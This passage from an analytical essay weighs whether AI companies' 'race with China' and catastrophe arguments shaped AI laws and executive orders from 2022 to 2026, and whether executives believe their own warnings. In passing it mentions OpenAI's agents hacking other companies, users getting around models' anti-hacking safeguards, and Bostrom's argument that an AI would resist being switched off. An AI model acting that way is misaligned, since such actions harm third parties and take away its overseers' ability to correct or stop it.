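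It is unclear whether such staff push offices toward or away from strict regulation. The former staffer told Wei that more technical expertise sometimes makes an office less likely to support the most extreme regulation. If so, a fellow whose funder fears catastrophe might talk a senator out of a crude ban.

Some people move directly between companies and government. Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's main AI appointees, had been a managing director at Scale AI. This gave the company a personal connection to the White House, although no public evidence shows that he used his position to help it. Sriram Krishnan, another appointee, had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Vice President JD Vance once worked for an investment firm run by Palantir co-founder Peter Thiel, who spent $15 million supporting Vance's 2022 Senate campaign.

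People also move from government to companies. The top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate's majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first private forum on AI, according to one of Wei's interviewees. In France, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in the start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company.

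These moves give companies access, but they don't show why an official holds a view. Trump presumably chose Krishnan partly because they already agreed about AI. An official with no industry background might have given him the same advice, and if the administration had wanted different advice, it could have hired someone else.

### From access to a changed decision

Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab tried to cover all these channels in its study of regulatory capture. It listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and private meetings to "playing victim", and searched for them in 100 news articles. Of these, 75 were Reuters reports from a systematic search, and 25 came from a collection of articles the lab had assembled because they dealt with industry influence.

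The results depended heavily on which articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second, and staff moves appeared in 24% and 5%. Neither set measures how often companies lobby. The Reuters figures are a better guide to ordinary news coverage, but they may understate how common lobbying is because reporters don't mention every meeting.

The labels also depended on judgement. Two people read each article separately, and before discussing their answers they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. They then discussed each disagreement and dropped labels they couldn't agree on, but another pair of readers might well have reached a different total.

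In the study, appeals to the national interest, including warnings about falling behind and "the AI race", were the third most common justification, after stifled innovation and red tape. They appeared in between 12 and 15 of the 100 articles. At least in news coverage of these events, the industry argued against regulation more often by citing ordinary burdens than by citing a contest with China.

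The researchers state that they did not test whether any mechanism caused a regulatory outcome. The headline of Trinity College Dublin's announcement, *Big AI’s control of narrative and regulation poses significant threat* (2026), goes further and refers to the industry's "control" of regulation, which a count of news reports cannot establish.

The same difficulty affects nearly all the evidence on influence. Suppose that 60 of 100 legislators already oppose an AI bill, the other 40 favor it, and a super PAC supports only the 60. If they all vote as they already intended, the votes will match the money perfectly even though the money changed none of them. The money may have helped some of the 60 win their seats, but only their election results could show that. Similarly, a senator who talks like Altman may have learned from him, or both may be repeating what they read in the same newspaper.

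Stronger evidence would come from following a single decision closely. If a company makes a written request for a change, the next draft contains it, and nobody else had asked for it, the company probably had some effect. An official's private notes could answer questions that the drafts leave open. Researchers could also take legislators who had similar views before a campaign began and compare those the company then approached with those it didn't. Bills are the best place to look for such evidence, because legislatures publish successive versions and companies' letters about them are dated.

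## What happened when the arguments met actual laws

An argument probably influenced a law, a veto or an executive order if it passes four checks:

- Timing: someone put the argument to the decision-maker before the decision.
- Stated reason: the decision-maker gave that argument as a reason.
- Match: the result was what the people making the argument had asked for.
- Rivals: other explanations of the decision are weaker.

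The reasons politicians give are easy to find but prove little about what persuaded them, because they can choose whichever reason sounds best. Companies also win with arguments that have nothing to do with China or superintelligence, in which case the race argument did not influence the outcome.

### OpenAI and the European Union's AI Act

Altman toured the world for much of the spring of 2023, calling for AI regulation. In June, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In a paper it gave European officials in September 2022, the company objected to proposals that could have put general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 in the Act's high-risk category, which carries heavy testing and documentation duties. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though people could use it in high-risk ways. The text that the European Parliament approved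 in June 2023 drew a similar distinction and gave makers of general-purpose models a separate, shorter list of duties.

The timing of OpenAI's request and its match with the Act are consistent with the request having influenced the law. But Google and Microsoft had asked for much the same thing, and lawmakers also had a good reason to agree, since most people who use a chatbot are doing nothing dangerous with it. This is decent evidence that the industry influenced the Act, but not that talk of China or superintelligence did, because OpenAI's argument was about how people use the software.

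European politicians made their own version of the race argument, that Europe was losing to both America and China. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect European developers such as Mistral, but negotiators agreed on binding rules a month later. Every maker of a general-purpose model must document it and publish a summary of its training data, with some exceptions for open models. Those who train a model with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold California later chose, must also assess and reduce the most serious risks. These duties took effect in August 2025.

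### California's SB 1047

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to test whether such a model could help cause mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, and to keep the ability to shut it down. OpenAI told the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that AI mattered too much to national security and American competitiveness for a state to regulate it. Andreessen Horowitz warned on its campaign website that China could take the lead. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, after both firms had made their arguments.

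Governor Gavin Newsom did not mention China in his message vetoing California's SB 1047. His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was being used in a risky setting. He worried about holding back innovation, and pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

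Newsom's stated reasons included the more ordinary argument that regulation stifles innovation, but not the race with China. He may have had China in mind and left it out, but it is hard to see why a governor would hide such a popular reason. People with no AI company to protect, including Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress, also pressured him.

The best evidence of company influence comes from the month before the veto. Anthropic wrote to legislators in July asking for changes. In August, Wiener dropped a planned state agency and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue developers before any harm occurs, and he publicly credited Anthropic's suggestions. The timing, his stated reason and the match between the requests and the amendments all suggest that Anthropic influenced the bill, although other critics had wanted some of the same changes. Anthropic had argued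 mainly about which legal tools would work, so fear of China does not explain the amendments.

### The ten-year ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a huge budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. OpenAI had asked for preemption two months earlier, citing competition with China. The bill passed by one vote, and one of the Republicans who voted for it, Marjorie Taylor Greene, later admitted she had not known the provision was in it. The vote is therefore weak evidence of how many members the race argument had persuaded.

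Greene then promised to vote against the final bill unless the Senate removed the ban, which she called a violation of states' rights (Caldwell, 2025, *Speaker Johnson, Marjorie Taylor Greene at Loggerheads on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). Speaker Mike Johnson defended the ban, telling The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that if Democratic states smothered AI with regulation, America could end up in "a compromised position against our enemies, China and others". He added that some of the analysis behind this was classified.

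On July 1 the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. The ban had more support than the vote suggests. A few days earlier Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed with Ted Cruz on a five-year version that seemed to have a real chance of passing. When Blackburn pulled out, the ban was lost, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Blackburn worried about children's safety and about musicians whose voices AI can imitate. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also opposed the ban because it would have taken away their power to act.

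This is the clearest failure of the race argument. Its supporters made it early and repeatedly, and the Speaker of the House adopted it, but they still lost. Samm Sacks described it as an "open secret" that attaching the word China to anything gets it done, but that tactic had limits when state governments stood to lose.

Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, met frontier AI developers and venture capitalists on a trip to Silicon Valley, an aide told Axios, and they told him that everything was worth it to win against China. Murphy came away sceptical and later called the idea that regulation would make the United States lose the race a "fraud". He thought the companies were mostly racing each other.

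### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study how California should regulate frontier models, and Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, that drew on their report. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law requires large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It does not require outside audits or anyone's approval before a release.

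Anthropic supported the bill. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to accept compliance with federal or European standards instead of the state's. The law allows something similar only for incident reports, and only with federal rules.

New York also weakened its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The super PAC Leading the Future said such laws would open the door for China. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December, but only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with language close to California's. The changes removed the ban on risky releases and cut the largest fine to $3 million.

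Hochul's stated reason was that New York and California should have a common standard. This matched the companies' argument about a patchwork of state laws, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. The argument about a race with China was less effective, because it was an argument against having such laws at all. Warnings of catastrophe were fairly effective. Both laws address catastrophic risks, which few legislators had thought about before 2023 and which people at AI companies had helped bring to their attention. But the final texts mostly require what the leading developers already said they did.

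### The December 2025 order against state laws

Supporters of preemption lost in the Senate but tried again in the autumn. Trump posted on his social network that America must have one federal standard or "China will easily catch us", and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, considered adding a ban on state AI rules to the annual defence bill, according to the news aggregator Feedbagel's *Republicans Seek to Revive Federal AI Regulation Preemption in Defense Bill*. Congress left the ban out of the bill.

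On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. He declared that America was in a race with adversaries for supremacy in AI and that its companies could win only if they were free of cumbersome regulation. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws, and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states with such laws. But a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the companies still did not have preemption.

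The order's timing and stated reason clearly fit the claim that the race argument influenced it, but other explanations are harder to rule out. Trump dislikes regulation in general, and companies would want one set of rules even if there were no race with China. Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* discussed the order alongside Trump's decision the same week to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. Together, the two decisions look more like help for American companies' sales than an attempt to keep China behind.

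The White House also applied its objection to state laws unevenly. In May 2026 Semafor reported that OpenAI was trying to get state regulations passed and that the White House had approved the effort. If that is right, officials cared about which state laws passed and who wanted them, not only about how the laws would affect the race with China.

### Why Trump postponed his own order in May 2026

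In the spring of 2026, parts of the administration came to believe that the government should see models like Anthropic's Mythos before the public did, because Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Officials drafted an order under which developers could voluntarily give security agencies access to their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI both indicated support, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on May 21.

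Trump delayed an executive order on cyber threats about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way to Washington. "I think it gets in the way of — you know, we're leading China," he told reporters. He also said that AI was bringing in a great many jobs and that the order "could have been a blocker" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*).

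Trump spoke to David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). Sacks had left his White House job in March but still attended briefings on the order, and had reportedly said he would not oppose it. On Thursday morning he called Trump without telling the officials who had worked on the order. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he warned Trump that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American companies and give China the lead. Musk publicly disputed that he had pressed for the delay, according to the payments and technology site PYMNTS.

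The calls very likely mattered, because Trump had agreed to sign and nothing else is known to have changed overnight. It is less clear which part of the calls persuaded him. A source told Axios that the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Agencies' roles were also in dispute. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies both wanted to run the tests, and people in the industry asked why the Treasury had a leading part in fixing software flaws.

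Trump mentions China in most of what he says about AI, so his mention of it here is weak evidence that fear of China was his real reason. Suppose his real reason was equally likely to be fear of China or a general dislike of regulation. If he would cite China 90% of the time in the first case and 70% of the time in the second, then his citing it raises the probability that China was the real reason only from 50% to 56%.

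Two frontier developers wanted the order, while the heads of Meta and xAI reportedly helped to stop it. Semafor's sources said the opponents succeeded because they could appeal to sympathetic officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office. The race argument may have worked mainly by giving those officials a respectable reason to do what they already wanted.

### What the June order required

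Trump signed the AI executive order in private on June 2, twelve days after refusing to. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the text as "nearly identical" to a leaked draft of the May version.

Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), which gave several agencies 60 days to set up a secret process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government select together. The order expressly rules out using any of this to create a mandatory licence.

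Most of the rest is about the government's own defences. Agencies had to strengthen their networks and hire more security specialists. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and fix software flaws.

The main change from the May draft was the cut from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Its managing director Sean Cooksey, a former lawyer for Vice President Vance, wrote that Sacks might have won the battle over the delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". The May draft already contained the ban on mandatory licensing, so that was not a concession to Sacks either.

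The May campaign won its backers a shorter review and a delay of less than two weeks. They lost on the larger question because Mythos had given the administration a concrete reason to want early access. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026), published in *Scientific American*, described the order as a fundamental shift from the administration's earlier hands-off approach.

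The voluntary vetting system soon looked less voluntary. Later in June the government banned two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against hacking. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that the government relied on export control law because America has no safety law written for AI. Officials had mostly used export controls to keep American technology from rivals such as China, not to take it off the market at home. Adam Thierer, a fellow at a libertarian think tank, concluded that the vetting was "not voluntary at all", in remarks that appear in R Street Institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026).

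Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this in May. They argued that without a settled process, the government would still interfere with AI models, but through back channels and case by case. Rozenshtein has since joined Anthropic, but he made the prediction before the ban.

### The September call for a slowdown

The administration also drafted an order to create a self-regulatory organisation for companies that build the most advanced models, an idea close to the standards body Hassabis had proposed. Officials circulated the draft for some weeks before it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Nobody signed or voted on the draft, so there is no official reason why it stalled. Supporters of the race argument had cause to be pleased, but that does not show that their argument succeeded.

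Amodei called for a slowdown on September 12. The next day, Johnson told CNN that Congress could not impose a moratorium "because China will overlap us" (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) reported that he wanted to resist any "emergency moratorium". Two days later, he told reporters that companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. Trump also cited America's lead over China when discussing the slowdown.

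This is the clearest case of the race argument being the stated reason for an outcome. But most of the companies that had used the argument for years were now on the other side. Altman, Hassabis, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella all backed Amodei's call to some degree. Sacks and Jensen Huang, whose company might sell fewer chips in a slowdown, got what they wanted.

Johnson already knew the argument before that week, having used it in June 2025 to defend the ban on state laws. In March 2026 he and other House leaders promised to help America "beat China in the global AI race" by passing a national framework (House Judiciary Committee, *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework*, 2026). Four days later he summed up his approach as "regulate only where we must" in a speech published by the Office of the Speaker (2026). Companies had spent years telling politicians that slowing down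 meant losing to China, and the politicians still believed it after several of the companies had changed their minds.

Another reason Trump gave was that he didn't trust the people asking for regulation. He asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into bankruptcy, and he told Huang in a phone call on stage at a conference that the danger was "a hoax". Sacks called Amodei's proposal "regulatory capture" and said companies were afraid of lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Trump and Sacks were citing the companies' self-interest to argue for leaving them alone, though critics on the left had cited it to argue for stricter control.

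Amodei had not asked for the moratorium that Johnson rejected, and Johnson agreed with part of what Amodei wanted. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) quotes Johnson as saying on September 15, "I think you need independent auditors." He also wanted transparency from developers.

Senior officials had been meeting privately almost every day for months to plan possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced an accord with the industry on September 29, and that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Trump also signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence",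 which gave existing technology a new official name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the change as the start of "the Era of Super Intelligence".

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. He put his director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge. By December the force had told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year. The audit requirement had survived the talk of China, but the slowdown had not.

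### The bills before Congress in December

Congress did little in September. Eleven AI bills had left committee over the summer, including one that would have required outside audits, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until members had passed safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*). In the Senate, the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill, but in October they still appeared far from a deal (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*).

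By December 4, three serious bills had been proposed. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department to oversee tests of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The table draws on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), written for Transformer.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Two Democrats and a Republican | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan |
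| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Control over release | Commerce Secretary can block a model | Developer needs approval first | Government can block a model |
| Binding federal safety standards | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limits on how fast AI improves | Regulator can require them | None | None |

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes close to what Amodei had asked for in September and November, and his essays quite possibly influenced it. But it goes further by having the evaluators work for the government and making developers liable when their models do unintended harm to other people.

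Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups had also asked for strict rules. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, they called for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go beyond the federal rules. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and the summer's incidents with AI agents. Those events, rather than any essay, could well explain the bills.

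None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, even though preemption had been the industry's main request to Congress since early 2025. Both Johnson and Trump had defended preemption by citing China. Members of Congress wrote strict bills despite the race argument, but it may still keep those bills from passing. Only one Republican had signed on to any of them. The Democrats were due to take control of Congress in January, which improved the bills' chances of passing, but Trump could still veto them. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

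### What the public thinks

Surveys show that Americans want AI regulated, but provide much less evidence about how mentioning China affects that support. If hearing about China turned voters against regulation, legislators would have a good reason to use the race argument whether or not they believed it.

The day after Trump postponed his order, the Future of Life Institute published a poll of Republican voters. Kahn reported that 79% favoured government testing of AI models before release, and 87% wanted the government to have the power to block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, and it asked about safety and security, which most people support in principle. The higher figure for the second question may mean that appealing to national security can increase support for regulation, although the two questions differ in other ways.

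In a Gallup poll of about 3,000 American adults in the spring of 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted it to develop AI as fast as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious interest in that answer, since Eric Schmidt founded it to keep America ahead of China. But the question did not include a warning that China might win.

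In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 Americans. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between made-up proposals. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, left control to either governments or companies, and worked either nationally or internationally. These features varied at random, so the researchers could measure how much each one changed people's choices.

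Across all seven countries, people chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first (about 56% to 44%). That was roughly four times the effect of either of the other features. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. They also preferred government control to self-regulation, the opposite of what Johnson recommended in September, but had no clear preference between national and international rules. Political ideology made no difference. People with high incomes, higher education and professional jobs cared less about putting safety first, which may partly explain why politicians hear less demand for it than exists.

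The experiment still does not test the race argument, because "innovation" is a much milder word than "China". Someone willing to give up some innovation for safety might answer differently if it meant a Chinese victory. To test this directly, researchers could ask everyone the same question about a safety law and, for a random half, add a sentence saying that the law could let China take the lead in AI. They would need about 1,570 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point drop in support. Another group could read the same warning with a reply to it, since voters in real campaigns usually hear both sides.

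### Verdicts

The table applies the four checks to the race argument in each episode.

| Episode | Argument came first | Stated as a reason | Result matched | Main rival explanation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2022–2023 | Yes, in a European version | By some governments | No | OpenAI won a change with a different argument | Failed |
| Veto of SB 1047, 2024 | Yes | No | Yes | Newsom thought the bill aimed at the wrong models | Little sign of influence |
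| Ten-year ban on state laws, 2025 | Yes | Yes, by supporters | No | States' rights and children's safety mattered more | Failed |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act, 2025 | Yes | No | No, though both laws are mild | Governors wanted light, uniform rules | Failed to stop either law |
| Order against state laws, December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Trump's dislike of regulation | Probable influence, limited effect |
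| Postponed order, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for twelve days | Trump's dislike of regulation, disputes between agencies | Probable influence, soon mostly reversed |
| Signed order, June 2026 | Yes | Only as a general wish to lead | Partly, with 30 days instead of 90 | Ordinary bargaining over the length of the review | May have shortened the review |
| Self-regulatory body, 2026 | Unclear | None given | Unclear | Unclear | No verdict possible |
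| Slowdown, September 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes for Sacks and Nvidia, no for most frontier developers | Distrust of the companies' motives | Strong influence, against the wishes of many who had once used it |
| Bills in Congress, December 2026 | Yes | No vote yet | No vote yet | No vote yet | Has not kept strict bills off the table |

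## Self-interest or sincere belief

Why someone makes a claim and whether the claim is true are separate questions. A drug company profits from saying that its new medicine works, and the medicine may still work. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to judge a claim by its origin instead of by the evidence for it. Someone commits this fallacy by arguing that superintelligence can't be near because Altman gains from saying that it is, or that a researcher who gave up a fortune to warn of extinction must be right.

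*AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, argues that the AI industry does best if lawmakers prepare for AGI and it never comes, because they will have left the industry's ordinary products alone. One reader replied that dishonest people might well have an incentive to predict AGI, but that this did not change their own prediction that it was imminent. The author answered that the post argued against believing in imminent AGI solely because the industry says so, and was never about dates.

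Self-interest matters here because most people can't check what AI companies claim. When a computer can verify a proof line by line, it doesn't matter who owns shares in the company that found it. But a senator can't inspect a model that OpenAI has not released, or measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. The senator has to rely on what people say, and how far to trust them depends on whether they would say the same thing if they had nothing to gain.

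### How much an interested speaker's word is worth

Suppose the senator starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that superintelligence will arrive within five years, and then hears someone predict that it will. If the speaker would make this prediction with probability a when it is true and b when it is false, the senator's new estimate should be:

new estimate = 0.30a / (0.30a + 0.70b)

An executive who is trying to raise money might have a 95% chance of making the prediction if it is true and an 80% chance if it is false. Hearing it would then raise the senator's estimate only from 30% to about 34%. A speaker with nothing to gain might have an 80% chance of making it if it is true and a 20% chance if it is false, which would raise the estimate to about 63%. Eight such executives would raise it as much only if they had all formed their views independently, which people in one industry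 rarely do.

An executive's refusal to make the prediction is much stronger evidence. He would stay silent only 5% of the time if the prediction were true and 20% if it were false, so his silence should lower the estimate to about 10%. An outsider's silence would lower it by the same amount. A financial interest makes a speaker's statements nearly useless as evidence only when they serve that interest.

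These probabilities are invented, and people disagree mostly about b. *AGI Hype* is too pessimistic in saying that it is impossible to present evidence of the industry's intentions. Executives' statements from before they had anything to sell, their messages to one another and what they have given up are all evidence of how readily they would make these claims without believing them.

### Before there was anything to sell

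In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine cleverer than any human could design a still cleverer one. He argued that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided they could keep it under control. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Neither had an AI company to promote. OpenAI began in December 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so their executives did not invent the fear to sell chatbots, though they could still have found it useful.

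Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many of the founders' private messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects emails from 2015 onwards. In May 2015, before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not", so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and said they would of course support all regulation. Altman had no investors to impress yet, but he was trying to recruit Musk, who was very rich and known to fear AI.

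In a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman wrote, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies," and said he wanted OpenAI to put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" he saw elsewhere. In the same email, he called the moral high ground "our biggest tool" and reported that he and Sutskever could convince reputable people that AGI might happen within ten years, and that those people had a "very large appetite for investments". This is about as close as the public record comes to a founder explaining that predictions of AGI raise money, though nothing in the email suggests he thought the prediction was false.

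The founders also discussed China privately. On July 21, 2017, Musk forwarded a New York Times article about Beijing's plan for AI and wrote that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. "Maybe another reason to change course," he added. Brockman agreed, and outlined a move from a non-profit to a for-profit company in 2018 and eventually to a government project. Their concern about China may well have been real, but it supported a change they already favoured. A week earlier, Brockman had told a colleague that he, Sutskever and Musk doubted whether a non-profit was still the right structure.

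Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, also says he was thinking about China. According to *'He wanted to be CEO'* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he told Fortune that he had seen Baidu recruiting engineers near Google's headquarters and wanted another AI effort in the West. Khosla put in $50 million, twice his largest previous initial investment, and sent his own investors a letter of apology. The letter shows that he knew the investment looked foolhardy, but it is weaker evidence of his motive, because he gave the China explanation years later, when the stake had made him a fortune.

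Some of the messages do support the self-interest reading. In 2017 Brockman wrote in his private notes, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). There is also one clear gap between OpenAI's public and private reasons. It had presented openness as a principle, but in January 2016 Sutskever told his co-founders that it would be fine to stop sharing the science as AI got closer, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Musk agreed in his reply.

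The published messages don't show any founder privately dismissing the danger he warned about in public. This is evidence against the view that the founders promoted, out of self-interest, a fear they didn't share, but only moderate evidence, because both sides chose what to publish. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes notes of a 2017 call in which Sutskever wanted the mission to be "to minimize ex risk", meaning existential risk, and Musk called it vital not to "lose moral high ground". Musk's lawyers were trying to prove a broken promise about a charity, so they may never have looked for messages that dismissed the danger. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Fortune (2026), so the verdict did not settle who had been honest. Most of the messages also date from before 2019, when Anthropic did not yet exist.

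### Scientists and staff who share the fear

Many people who don't run AI companies are also worried about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's models, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell have warned of them from universities. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, the typical respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Most of them answered before ChatGPT's release, when there was less money to be made from the subject.

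When the survey asked about humanity losing control of AI, the typical answer rose to 10%. That makes little sense, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all of them together. The researchers were evidently worried, but their numbers are very rough. They were also less convinced that AGI was near. *AGI Hype* cites a 2025 survey by a scientific association in which 76% of respondents thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI.

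The best recent evidence comes from people who have left AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, 2026). He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). He still had a financial interest in OpenAI because he owned shares in it, but publicly accusing the company of behaving irresponsibly was unlikely to raise their price.

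Coxon wrote that the warnings were "not a marketing stunt" and that executives toned them down for the press while expressing fear in private. The theory that executives don't believe their own warnings predicts the opposite. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes two colleagues who backed him up. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company was not clearly on track to prevent it. Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. This may be because senior people know more, or because the most worried people joined first.

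Coxon, an insider, vouches for his colleagues' fear of AI but is more skeptical of their talk about rivals. He told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed to have "excessive paranoia" about both OpenAI and China, which could help to justify pushing ahead.

Most staff stay, and their beliefs are harder to determine. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter asking for tools to slow down automated AI development. In Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026), 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. The survey suggests that Anthropic's forecasts reflect what its employees think. But Anthropic published the survey itself, and the respondents work for a company whose value depends on how capable AI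 becomes. The survey also measured expectations of progress, not fear of catastrophe.

### Timing, acceleration and changes of position

Critics point out that companies tend to issue these warnings when they are raising money. An article in The New Republic noted that Amodei published his June 2026 policy essay soon after news that Anthropic was nearing a valuation of $1 trillion. According to Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026), he called for a slowdown in September, a day after the press reported plans for an enormous share sale.

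These coincidences are weak evidence, because in 2026 Anthropic was almost always raising money. It closed a funding round in late May and filed confidentially for its listing in June. The press reported its plans on September 11, and the company published its prospectus on October 26 and sold its shares on November 19. About half of the days from May to November fell within two weeks of one of those events. The September essay also came four days after Coxon resigned and two months after OpenAI's agents hacked other companies, either of which could explain its date.

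Amodei's warnings about jobs became milder as the share sale approached. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he had predicted AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but by August was describing it as a multiplier of people's output, and that Altman had made a similar change. This fits the amplification version of the self-interest reading better than the dates of the essays do, since mass unemployment is an unpopular selling point. But if critics count both louder and milder warnings before a share sale as marketing, neither kind of change can test their claim.

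The companies' continued acceleration is harder to explain away. On August 28, OpenAI began training a model it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, while some of its largest training runs were still on hold. Anthropic called for a slowdown after agreeing to buy computing power from four suppliers, one of them for $45 billion, according to Global Times. Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in the same month he incorporated xAI.

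People who sincerely fear AI might still behave this way if they think that stopping alone would only let someone worse take the lead. Altman was already reasoning like this in 2015, when he had no company to defend. But the argument suits any company that wants to carry on, since it can always point to a less careful rival.

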